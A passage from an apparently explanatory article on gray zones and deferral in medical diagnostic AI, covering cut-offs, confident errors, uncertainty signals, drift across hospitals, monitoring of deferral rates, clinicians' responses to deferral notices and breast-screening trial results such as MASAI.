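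Nor does any of these methods limit the risk of an individual patient just below the lower edge.

### What regulators ask for

Biswas, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), advises developers to report intermediate results in a table like the one for Elecsys. She considers sensitivity and specificity unsuitable as the main measures for tests with intermediate results. These are one statistician's recommendations in a conference paper, not a formal rule.

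A blood test for signs of Alzheimer's disease shows how a gray zone can appear on an official label. The test, which the FDA cleared in 2025, divides the level of one protein, p-tau217, by that of another, β-amyloid 1-42. A high ratio suggests amyloid plaques in the brain. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* gives two cut-offs and an instruction for each result:

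| Ratio | Result | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00370 or lower | Negative | Look for other causes of cognitive decline |
| 0.00371 to 0.00737 | Indeterminate | Consider further testing |
| 0.00738 or higher | Positive | Amyloid is likely, but this does not establish Alzheimer's disease |

The label also distinguishes failed measurements from indeterminate results. If protein levels outside the measurable range make the ratio impossible to calculate, the laboratory retests the sample, and if that fails too, the ratio remains undetermined. A middle result doesn't have to be reported as neutral if the data favor one outcome. An older spinal fluid test from the same company calls its middle range "likely positive" because patients in that range are more likely than not to have a positive brain scan.

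The company's study included 499 people with cognitive impairment. According to the FDA, brain scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones, and fewer than 20% of patients had an indeterminate result. The first two figures are predictive values, so they apply to patients with a similar prevalence of amyloid. The label therefore limits the test to people aged 50 or older with symptoms in specialized care and excludes screening.

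In April 2026 the FDA formally placed this type of test in class II, the middle of its three risk classes, with special controls (requirements specific to the type). In August it cleared another test of this type, PrecivityAD2 (FDA, 2026).

European law is more general. The EU's 2017 regulation on laboratory tests requires manufacturers to establish clinical performance, such as sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, where relevant. The 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight and their instructions to state their accuracy and the measures used. Neither law, as adopted, specifies how to count patients for whom the system gives no verdict, so a manufacturer could meet the wording by reporting accuracy for only the cases the system did not defer.

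## Errors outside the gray zone, and edges that drift

A gray zone catches patients who score near the cut-off, but some errors lie far from it. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* (2019), an AI scored 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer, on a scale of 1 to 10. Ruling out every mammogram that scored 5 or lower would have nearly halved the radiologists' workload but missed 7% of the cancers. Ruling out only those that scored 1 or 2 would have cut the workload by 17% and still missed 1% of the cancers, or about 7.

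A confident error is a wrong classification with a score far from the cut-off. The most dangerous kind occurs when a patient with the disease scores far below the gray zone's lower edge, because no clinician sees the case.

In the two-curve model, only about 1 in 740 diseased patients scores below −1. But suppose 3 of the 100 diseased patients have a rare subtype that the AI can't distinguish from healthy patients, so their scores follow the healthy curve. With a gray zone from 0.5 to 1.5, the system rules out disease in 2 of the 3. A developer would hardly notice, because the deferral rate is still 24% and the AUC only drops from 0.92 to 0.91. Catching 95% of patients with this subtype would require moving the lower edge to −1.64, and the system would then defer 83% of all patients.

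### How a sick patient gets a very low score

Atrophy-like prostate cancer is a rare subtype that resembles harmless shrunken glands. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022), Olsson and colleagues' AI called 3 of 11 biopsies of this subtype benign. An AI can also miss a cancer when a poor image leaves the tumor outside the frame, because it then scores only the healthy tissue. An unfamiliar scanner may change colors or contrast enough to hide the pattern the model learned.

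The model may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but isn't part of the disease. For example, an AI that detects collapsed lungs can learn to recognize the chest drains doctors use to treat them. It may then give low scores to untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

Testing a model on patients for whom a shortcut is useless can show whether the model depends on it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* with BRAVE, an AI that reads microscope slides of breast tissue. BRAVE predicted mutations in the *TP53* gene about as well within a single tumor subtype (AUC 0.835) as across all patients (0.830). These mutations are more common in some subtypes, so the result suggests that BRAVE was not just recognizing the subtype.

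### Signals beyond the score

A developer can train several models and measure how much their scores for a patient differ. With a single model, the developer can repeat the prediction on flipped or rotated copies of the image, or with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much the score varies. A novelty detector measures how much an image differs from the training images.

Some measures that seem different from the score add no information to it. Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, point out that entropy, margin and distance from 50% all rank cases identically when there are only two possible verdicts, so using any of them at a given deferral rate defers the same cases.

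Disagreement between models can add information, but models trained on the same images may make the same mistakes. Repeated predictions from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) describes a network that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. If the network makes thirty predictions for one pixel, each with random parts switched off, the predicted probability of a vessel might always fall between 3% and 8%, even if the pixel belongs to one.

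Novelty detectors can use more information than the score. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied networks that classify everyday photographs. One of these networks converts each photograph into 768 numbers, then calculates a score from them. Near any photograph, those numbers can change in 767 independent directions with almost no effect on the score, so a very unusual image can still get an ordinary score.

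Even so, most novelty detectors are worse than the plain score at finding errors, because unusual images can be easy to classify and typical ones hard. Shin and Kim's detector compares an image with correctly classified training images of the predicted class, then combines the result with the score. This combination matched or beat the score alone in 382 of 385 tests, but the gains were small where the score already worked well. For two versions of the same network, the AUC for finding errors rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

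### What a second signal added in recent comparisons

Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues reported the largest gain, in *DEGRE* at the AAAI conference in 2026. For each of 12 medical imaging datasets, they trained three or five models, then a small network that predicts whether the models' combined prediction is wrong. The network uses the models' average confidence and a measure of their disagreement. It lowered the error rate, averaged over all deferral rates, by 68% compared with using average confidence alone.

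Disagreement probably does not explain this. The paper's formula for disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction, which is the same whether two models give a patient 10% and 90% or both give 50%, since the average is 50% either way. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the formula therefore adds no information beyond the average score.

The benefit is also much smaller at the settings the researchers chose. On one set of CT scans for bleeding in the brain, the averaged error rate fell to a fifth, but the number of mistakes at those settings changed only slightly, judging by the published percentages. With five models, the ordinary method deferred 15 of 324 scans and got 16 of the others wrong, while the new method deferred 24 and got about 14 wrong. On another set, which apparently had only 30 test scans, both methods left 2 errors, although the new one deferred 2 scans instead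 of 5. Neither of the study's two novelty detectors beat plain confidence on any of the six datasets with detailed results.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* that the plain score did as well or better at a new site. They tested an AI that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, using 196 questions about X-rays from the collection it had trained on and 861 about X-rays from another.

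| Method | Accuracy, familiar site | Accuracy, new site | AUC for finding errors, new site | Share answered at a 5% error rate, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prediction | 81% | 91% | 0.862 | 88.5% |
| One model, ten randomized predictions | 81% | 92% | 0.856 | 88.4% |
| Average of five models | 86% | 73% | 0.751 | 23.8% |

The five models did best on familiar data, but their accuracy at the new site ranged from 52% to 92%, so the average mixed good models with bad ones. The randomization affected only a small part of the network, so the ten randomized predictions hardly differed from one another. A different design might do better. The researchers also reworded each question, and the AI changed its answer at least once for 13% of the questions at the new site. The plain score predicted these changes with an AUC of 0.82, so it already contained much of the information that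 rewording could provide.

Repeated predictions have had mixed results elsewhere too. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy on brain tumor scans after deferring 5% of them, in a setting where a confidence estimate that takes less computation failed. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that the average prediction for altered copies of an image differs systematically from the prediction for the original, which violates an assumption of the method. That study used images of only 28 by 28 pixels.

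In a retina study from April 2026, Maganti multiplied the prediction's variation across six flipped or rotated copies of the image by its closeness to the cut-off. Deferring 12.1% of pixels with this rule lowered the error rate among the rest by 55%. Using the variation alone required deferring 13.2% for the same reduction, or about one more pixel in a hundred. Maganti used only 20 test images and didn't test closeness to the cut-off by itself.

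Multiplying the signals also makes the rule less suitable for catching confident errors. If the copies disagree but the average prediction is far from the cut-off, the product is small and the rule doesn't defer the pixel. A rule meant to catch confident errors should defer a case when either signal is high.

Maganti and Gowda's follow-up in October added the missing comparison between variation across altered copies and the plain score. Variation found errors better in seven of nine tests, usually by a small margin, and worse in two. In four of the nine, the method with the lower AUC for finding errors caught more of them when both methods deferred 20% of pixels. A hospital should therefore compare methods at the deferral rate it plans to use, and count the errors that remain outside the gray zone.

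### Strict edges on unusual biopsies

The prostate study by Olsson and colleagues was an early attempt to catch unreliable verdicts with conformal prediction. The method added no second signal to the AI's own probabilities. It only set very strict edges, with an allowed error rate of 0.1%.

On 794 biopsies from the familiar laboratory and scanners, the AI alone made 14 errors. With the strict edges, it made 1 error and deferred 175 cases (22%). On 179 biopsies of rare tissue types with few or no examples in the training data, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system deferred 143 cases (80%).

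Unusual tissue therefore often gets a middling score, and strict edges can catch it, but they also defer many more cases to clinicians. Two of the three remaining errors were normal glands that the AI called cancer, and the third was one of the atrophy-like cancers.

The error limits failed when images came from an unfamiliar scanner or laboratory. A statistical test could detect the change using 49 biopsies for a new scanner, and using 10 and 12 for two outside laboratories with other scanners. These were large changes, so a subtler one would take more biopsies to detect.

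Later models may be less sensitive to a change of scanner. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared three models on slides that were each scanned on three machines. Most slides got the same cancer grade on every machine, and most of the others differed by one grade. That is reassuring about grading, but it doesn't show how many scores would cross the edge of a gray zone.

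### The same edges after the scores move

Suppose a new scanner lowers every score in the two-curve model by 0.3, but the hospital keeps the gray zone at 0.5 to 1.5. The table shows the results of this shift and two others for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Scores | Ruled out | Missed | Deferred | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 629 | 7 | 242 | 60 |
| All 0.3 lower | 721 | 12 | 189 | 32 |
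| All 0.3 higher | 525 | 4 | 293 | 104 |
| Only diseased patients 0.3 lower | 634 | 12 | 248 | 60 |

The downward shift causes about 5 extra misses, an increase of 72%. Yet the hospital may think the system has improved, because clinicians receive fewer cases and the AI raises fewer false alarms. The AUC doesn't change, because every patient keeps the same rank. Lowering both edges by 0.3 would restore the original results.

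A new version of the model can cause the same problem, but the hospital can prevent it by running both versions on stored cases and setting new edges before switching.

When the patient population changes, the same score can correspond to a different risk, even if the model still ranks patients well. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes a model that predicts who will develop Alzheimer's disease. Of the 330 people used for training, 50.6% developed it, compared with 17.8% of the 411 people who joined later. The AUC for the later group was still 0.87. But if we correct only for the lower prevalence, a gray zone from 20% to 80% predicted risk would cover actual risks of about 5% to 46%. A patient just above the upper edge would then be classified as positive with an actual risk below 50%.

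The predicted risks were also too close to the middle. The calibration slope was 2.06, which means that the log-odds of disease varied between patients about twice as much as the model predicted. The researchers call the model overconfident, but a slope above 1 normally indicates underconfidence. Either way, they are right that it needs recalibration before clinical use.

### One edge at several hospitals

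Xu and colleagues set BRAVE's lower edge for frozen sections, the slides that pathologists read during an operation, so that it missed no cancers in 101 internal cases. They then applied the same edge at other hospitals to test how well it transferred. The numbers of missed cancers below follow from the published NPVs.

| Hospital | Cases | Ruled out | NPV | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
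| Internal test | 101 | 68 | 100% | 0 of at most 33 |
| H4 | 1,640 | 853 | 99.5% | 4 of 567 (0.7%) |
| H12 and H16 | 181 | 93 | 98.9% | 1 of 25 (4%) |
| H15 | 173 | 116 | 94.0% | 7 of 43 (16%) |

The NPV for all the outside hospitals together was 98.9%, but most of those cases came from H4. At H15, the system would have missed about one cancer in six, though that estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 30%.

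The edges can also fail at the hospital where they were set. For biopsies, Xu and colleagues set both edges on cases from H4, then applied them to 882 later biopsies from the same hospital. The NPV fell from 100% to 95.3%. The system ruled out 678 cases, including about 32 of the 212 cancers (15%). These were confident errors, because the lower edge was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues describe the ruled-out cases as safely excluded. They also report that the system ruled out 76.9% of negative cases, but that figure is the share of all cases.

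Drift may not be the only cause. The internal biopsy test contained at most 28 cancers, so even though it found no misses, the true miss rate could have been up to 10% from the start. A hospital that adopts edges from such a small sample could see more misses even if nothing has changed.

More elaborate deferral rules also do not always transfer well to new data. Maganti and Gowda trained rules on one dataset and applied them to another in 18 comparisons. In 9 of these, the transferred rule did significantly worse than one refitted to the new data, and in 4 it did significantly better.

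### Equal edges for unequal groups

An AI can also be less accurate for some groups of patients within the same hospital. In the next table, healthy patients score the same in every group, but the average score of diseased patients differs. The gray zone is still 0.5 to 1.5.

| Average score of diseased patients | Sensitivity with a single cut-off at 1 | Diseased patients ruled out | Diseased patients deferred | Sensitivity among patients with a verdict |
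|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 7% | 24% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 16% | 34% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | 34% | 24% |

The gray zone widens the gap between the first and last groups from 53 percentage points to 67. In the last group, most diseased patients score on the wrong side of the cut-off, and many of the correct verdicts are for patients only slightly above it, so the zone removes about half of the correct verdicts but only 28% of the wrong ones. The single cut-off would have missed 69% of this group's diseased patients, and clinicians now see a third of them, so the group may still benefit overall. But reporting only the AI's improved average accuracy would hide how poor its remaining verdicts are for this group.

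The same edges can also affect healthy patients unequally across groups. If healthy patients in one group score 0.5 higher than those in another, the edges defer 34% of them instead of 24% and give false alarms to 16% instead of 7%.

Xu and colleagues compared BRAVE's scores for difficult cases, such as samples with too little tissue, with its scores for all patients. Most comparisons showed no significant difference, but some included only four or five difficult cases with a particular diagnosis and so could have missed even a large difference.

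### A monitoring routine

A hospital can detect some changes long before it knows patients' final diagnoses. The table shows how many patients each check needs for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3 downward shift in the two-curve model, if its chance of a false alert is 5%.

| What the hospital tracks | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Average score | 120 tested |
| Deferral rate | 490 tested |
| Share of diagnosed patients whom the AI had ruled out | 200 diagnosed, from 2,000 tested |
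| Disease in a random sample of ruled-out patients | 2,600 audited |

The first two checks take little time and few resources, and the hospital can run them separately for each scanner and patient group. BRAVE's deferral rate for biopsies rose from 3.6% in the internal test to 22.4% in the later cases. An alert at five or more deferrals in 30 cases would have had about an 83% chance of detecting this rise within the first 30 later cases, and a 0.4% chance of a false alert if the true rate had stayed at 3.6%.

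But an alert doesn't prove that the edges are wrong, since the average score and deferral rate also change when more sick patients arrive. The edges can also be wrong when the deferral rate looks steady. If only the diseased patients' scores fall by 0.3, deferrals rise from 242 to 248 per 1,000 patients, too small a change to notice, while misses rise from 7 to 12.

The hospital therefore also needs to audit a random sample of ruled-out cases. Suppose it tests 10,000 patients a year and audits 5% of the rule-outs, or about 315 cases. It would expect to find 3 or 4 diseased patients. An alert set to go off at 8 such patients would have a 2% chance of doing so in a year if nothing had changed, and a 79% chance if the risk after a rule-out had tripled. The sample is too small to detect the 0.3 shift reliably, but it could reveal a serious failure. The hospital can also audit cases that a novelty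 detector flags, as long as it excludes them from its estimate of the miss rate.

Checking whether the AI had ruled out patients who were later diagnosed requires no extra readings. This check works best with a cancer registry, because patients may be diagnosed elsewhere. But the diagnosis can come long after the AI's decision, and a ruled-out patient may get no further tests until symptoms appear. Early results will therefore make the system look safer than it is.

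The hospital should set the alert limits before the system goes live and decide who can suspend automatic rule-outs. Frequent checks need stricter limits, because a 5% chance of a false alert at each monthly check means a false alert about every 20 months. For the second signal, Maganti suggests a minimum AUC of about 0.70 for finding errors, measured on a small labeled sample. If the AUC falls below that, clinicians should review whole images instead of selected pixels.

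After a serious alert, clinicians can read all the cases while the hospital looks for the cause. If a scanner has shifted every score by the same amount, correcting the scores is enough. If the population has changed, the hospital has to recalibrate the risks or set new edges. CoDoC's developers retuned their system on 40 local cases, but a hospital needs far more to confirm that the new edges miss few patients.

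## What clinicians do with deferred cases

Simulations of deferral, such as CoDoC's, assume that clinicians who are told the AI has abstained decide as they would without AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states and found it only partly true.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Each clinician worked through nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, a common and often misdiagnosed cause of hospital admission. The nine came from a set of 45 that the researchers prepared from real patients. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of them, or none. For each disease, the clinician judged how likely it was and then decided whether to give the standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure,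 or steroids for COPD.

The clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI scored each disease from 0 to 100. A random 125 of the clinicians saw every score, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which of the 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 11% of the 28 they withheld were right. The results below cover just those 28.

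| | No AI | All predictions shown | Mostly wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 percentage points higher than without AI, a relative increase of 35%. Accuracy recovered less than half of what it had lost, though the remaining gap of 7 points could be due to chance.

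The 2025 version of the paper reported diagnostic accuracy first, which looks better. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with the wrong predictions and 64% when those predictions were withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste may explain part of the rise in missed treatments. The comparison between the two randomized groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, clinicians who saw no score for patients with heart failure missed as many treatments as those who mostly saw a falsely low one.

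In practice, cases can't be selected for a gray zone by their true diagnosis, so it would hide many correct predictions along with the wrong ones. The benefit would therefore probably be smaller than in this experiment. The experiment also used written cases in an online survey, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients.

If the effect carries over, it would noticeably reduce the simulated benefits. In the two-curve test, a gray zone from 0.5 to 1.5 prevents 4.4 misses per 100 diseased patients compared with a single cut-off, assuming the clinician misses 20% of deferred patients with the disease. If the deferral notice raised that miss rate by 35%, to 27%, the zone would prevent only 2.6.

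### Why "no verdict" may look like "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent a misunderstanding. Before clinicians saw any deferrals, they had to pick the correct meaning of a deferral from three options. The correct answer was that the tool was giving no opinion either way and that they should judge for themselves. Explaining this once at the start apparently isn't enough.

The display may be part of the reason. Suppose the screen shows 90 for pneumonia, 15 for COPD and no score for heart failure. Pneumonia already explains the breathlessness, and a disease with a score comes to mind more easily than one without. The researchers suggest this, and also that some clinicians took a deferral to mean the disease was absent. Third, they suggest that deferral made the cases seem harder and prompted slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to diagnostic errors.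 This explanation seems the weakest of the three, because average perceived difficulty rose only from 1.17 to 1.27 on a four-point scale.

Reading a deferral as "probably negative" can be reasonable when few deferred patients have the disease, as in the two-curve example, where only 24 of 242 do. In the experiment, about half of the withheld diseases were present, so that guess would have been wrong about half the time. A hospital could state its own figure in the notice, for example that 10 in 100 patients with this result turn out to have the disease.

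The notice could also state plainly that the result is not negative, and the software could ask for a judgment on the deferred disease before showing the scores for the others. These ideas are untested, since the experiment used only one wording. Wording may matter, because *The message matters* reports that changing the yes-or-no recommendations of computer-aided detection affects how well people find cancers when cancer is rare.

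Familiarity with AI might help too. Missed treatments rose from 35% to 37% among clinicians who had used AI in practice, and from 30% to 43% among the others. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the intervals are wide.

An AI's abstentions can also affect how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight financial decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or withheld it twice. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions. People who rated themselves as financially skilled accepted that advice 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it had not. The others accepted it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

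If a hospital shows clinicians the AI's verdicts outside the gray zone, having a gray zone could therefore make confident clinicians more willing to accept those verdicts. Whether that is good depends on how accurate the verdicts are. The experiment gave people only sound financial advice, so it can't show whether they would also accept more bad advice.

### A different mix of cases

A clinician's error rate also depends on how common disease is among the cases they read. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, so the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. The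 false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the study session, not a significant difference.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target want stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. But a change in threshold alone can't explain this result. If scores followed two normal curves of equal width, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false alarms from 20% to about 42%. The radiologists did better than that, perhaps because they concentrated harder in a test, or by chance.

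*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a much larger increase in false alarms. Half of the 758 women in this Swedish study had cancer. The original screeners found 61% of the cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The study's readers, working without AI, found 81%, but their specificity was 67%. They couldn't see earlier mammograms, which may have caused some of the false alarms.

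Both studies compared ordinary screening with a group in which half the women had cancer. A gray zone would usually change the proportion of patients with the disease far less. The table uses the two-curve test and the earlier screening example of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| What the AI decides | Cases left for clinicians | Prevalence among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1.0% |
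| Rules out scores below −0.33 | 6,314 | 1.6% |
| Rules out below −0.33 and rules in above 1.64 | 5,755 | 0.6% |
| Rules out scores below 1.00 | 1,655 | 5.1% |

Removing easy negatives raises the prevalence of disease among deferred cases, but automatic rule-ins remove many of the sick patients and can push it below its original level. A hospital should therefore calculate the prevalence in its own deferred cases before expecting clinicians to become more alert. If prevalence does rise, clinicians' past reads will probably overstate their misses and understate their false alarms on these cases, the reverse of the pattern that Jabbour and colleagues found after a deferral notice. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger in practice.

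The prevalence effect can also go in either direction. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people usually become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, but they can also become more willing. Whether they learn after each case if they were right can determine which happens. Radiologists in screening often wait months or years for that feedback.

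Expectations also affect reading speed. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyzes two experiments in which experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were always abnormal. The radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when researchers told them that 9 were abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when told that 22 were. If clinicians treat deferred cases the same way, an AI that removes half the cases will save less than half the reading time.

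### Reading one difficult case after another

A pile without easy cases may also be more tiring. The closest evidence comes from Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, who reanalyzed six studies in which 41% to 76% of the images were abnormal. Where reading times were available, readers sped up by 9% to 23% during a session. The changes in accuracy varied:

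| Session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | +15 points | +8 points |
| 50 mammograms | −7 points (not significant) | +7 points (not significant) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 point (not significant) | +27 points |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 points | +5 points (not significant) |

In a session of 100 chest CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 points, but the scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for difficult ones.

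Readers improved in the shortest session and on the bone X-rays, so tiredness can't be the only influence. None of the studies compared a set of difficult cases with an ordinary set. But sensitivity fell sharply only in sessions of 100 cases, which is a reason to hand over deferred cases in batches of perhaps 50 or fewer.

### A notice, a score or a suggested reading

A hospital can hand over a deferred case with no AI output, with the score and a warning, or with a suggested reading and the reasons for it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared simpler versions of the first two. They asked 198 members of the public whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred, 20 with each kind of message. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the last column calculated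 from the published averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Here the deferral notice helped. Bondi and colleagues think people expected a difficult photograph and looked harder. In this task the AI gave either its whole answer or none, so there were no scores for other conditions to distract people, as there were in the hospital cases. The participants weren't clinicians, and overall accuracy can hide a shift from false alarms to misses. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern will hold for other tasks and levels of expertise.

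Showing the prediction did harm because people followed it more when it was wrong. Without a deferral notice, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. At those rates, showing the prediction helps only if the AI is right on more than 63% of deferred cases. The researchers had selected photographs on which it was right half the time, but it was right on only 58% of the full set of deferred photographs. In the two-curve example, the single cut-off correctly classifies 62% of patients in the gray zone, so a clinician who reacted in the same way would gain nothing from seeing its prediction.

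AI support had mixed effects on radiologists. In the Swedish study, it cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds and raised specificity from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. In an earlier study it cites, reading took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without. Neither study was limited to deferred cases. For the hospital cases, deferral notices made little difference to speed. The whole survey took a median of 20 minutes with deferrals and 19 without.

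Professional radiologists can also fail to make good use of a score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although two readers of the same image often make the same mistake. For a borderline case, showing the patient's history may therefore help more than showing a score of 0.52.

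A confident suggestion from the AI is riskier than a score with a warning. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was negative. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. A gray-zone display that labels a score just below the old cut-off "probably normal" could bring back the errors that deferral was supposed to prevent.

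### Guided deferral

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, try to limit this risk by giving clinicians reasons for and against a diagnosis. Their guided deferral system uses a language model to read radiologists' written reports and estimate the probability of a disorder. When the estimate is too close to 50%, the system defers the case to a clinician, along with the best reason for the diagnosis, the best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

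Strong and colleagues give an example in which the possible diagnosis is a narrowed nerve opening in the lower spine, with a stated probability of 60%. The report supports the diagnosis by describing narrowing at that level and a compressed nerve root, but it never names the disorder there, which counts against it. The reader can check both reasons against the report, which a score alone would not allow. Here the check would favor the diagnosis, because the missing name is weak evidence compared with a clear description.

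In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. They answered each case first, and if they disagreed with the model, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply adopting its answers.

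The pilot doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. Guidance appeared only after a disagreement, so participants also learned that the model had reached the opposite answer and got a second chance to think. Comparison with a group told only that the model disagreed would have isolated the effect of the reasons. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, no guidance appeared and the mistake stayed. Strong and colleagues report no reading times. Specialists may also have less to gain than researchers from other fields.

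Asking for the clinician's answer first is probably the most useful part of the design. It keeps an unreliable AI suggestion from influencing the clinician's first look, and it leaves a record of each one's separate answer, which matters if someone later has to establish responsibility for a missed diagnosis. It adds a step only when the two disagree.

German breast screening has used a similar order in cases where the AI was confident. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that a "safety net" prompt appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the prompts, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. In a gray zone, the AI's suggestions would be wrong more often, so radiologists would have to reject more of them.

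### Measuring the response locally

A hospital can test how its own clinicians react to a deferral notice by randomly attaching the notice to some deferred cases and not others. It has to mix the cases without a notice in with ordinary ones so that clinicians can't tell they were deferred. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 31% to 42% with 80% probability takes about 300 diseased patients in each group. In the two-curve example, 24 of every 1,000 patients tested are both diseased and deferred, so the hospital would need to test about 25,000 patients.

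Adding old cases with known diagnoses is faster, because several clinicians can read each one. Evans and colleagues gave these cases fictitious names and told radiologists that a case was part of the study only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Only a few cases should be added. In a laboratory simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that people detected more of the real targets when extra ones were added, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

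Practice outside the normal workflow avoids that problem. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that most laboratory attempts to correct the prevalence effect failed, but brief practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help people find rare targets afterwards. Most of that work used baggage X-rays, so radiologists may respond differently.

Having clinicians read comparable sets of cases with known diagnoses once a year could also show whether they lose skill when they stop seeing routine cases. The deferral experiments with clinicians, researchers and the public each used a short series of cases, so they were too brief to detect such a loss.

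## Results from trials and routine use

Most of the prospective evidence on sorting patients by AI score comes from breast screening. Three large studies have reported results: MASAI in Sweden, PRAIM in Germany and AITIC in Spain. In all three, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so none shows directly what happens to women whose images no human reads. They do record how many cancers radiologists found in low-scoring mammograms, and an automatic rule-out would have missed those cancers.

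### MASAI: one reader or two

In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Scores above 9.8 carried an extra warning, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

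These edges were based on shares of examinations, with no explicit limit on errors. The AI's scale is meant to put about 10% of examinations in each band, but only 7.2% in this population scored 10. The researchers chose 9.8 to mark the top 1%. Fewer than 1% of examinations got no score, mostly because the software failed, and the protocol sent those to ordinary double reading.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) adds the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screen.

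| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

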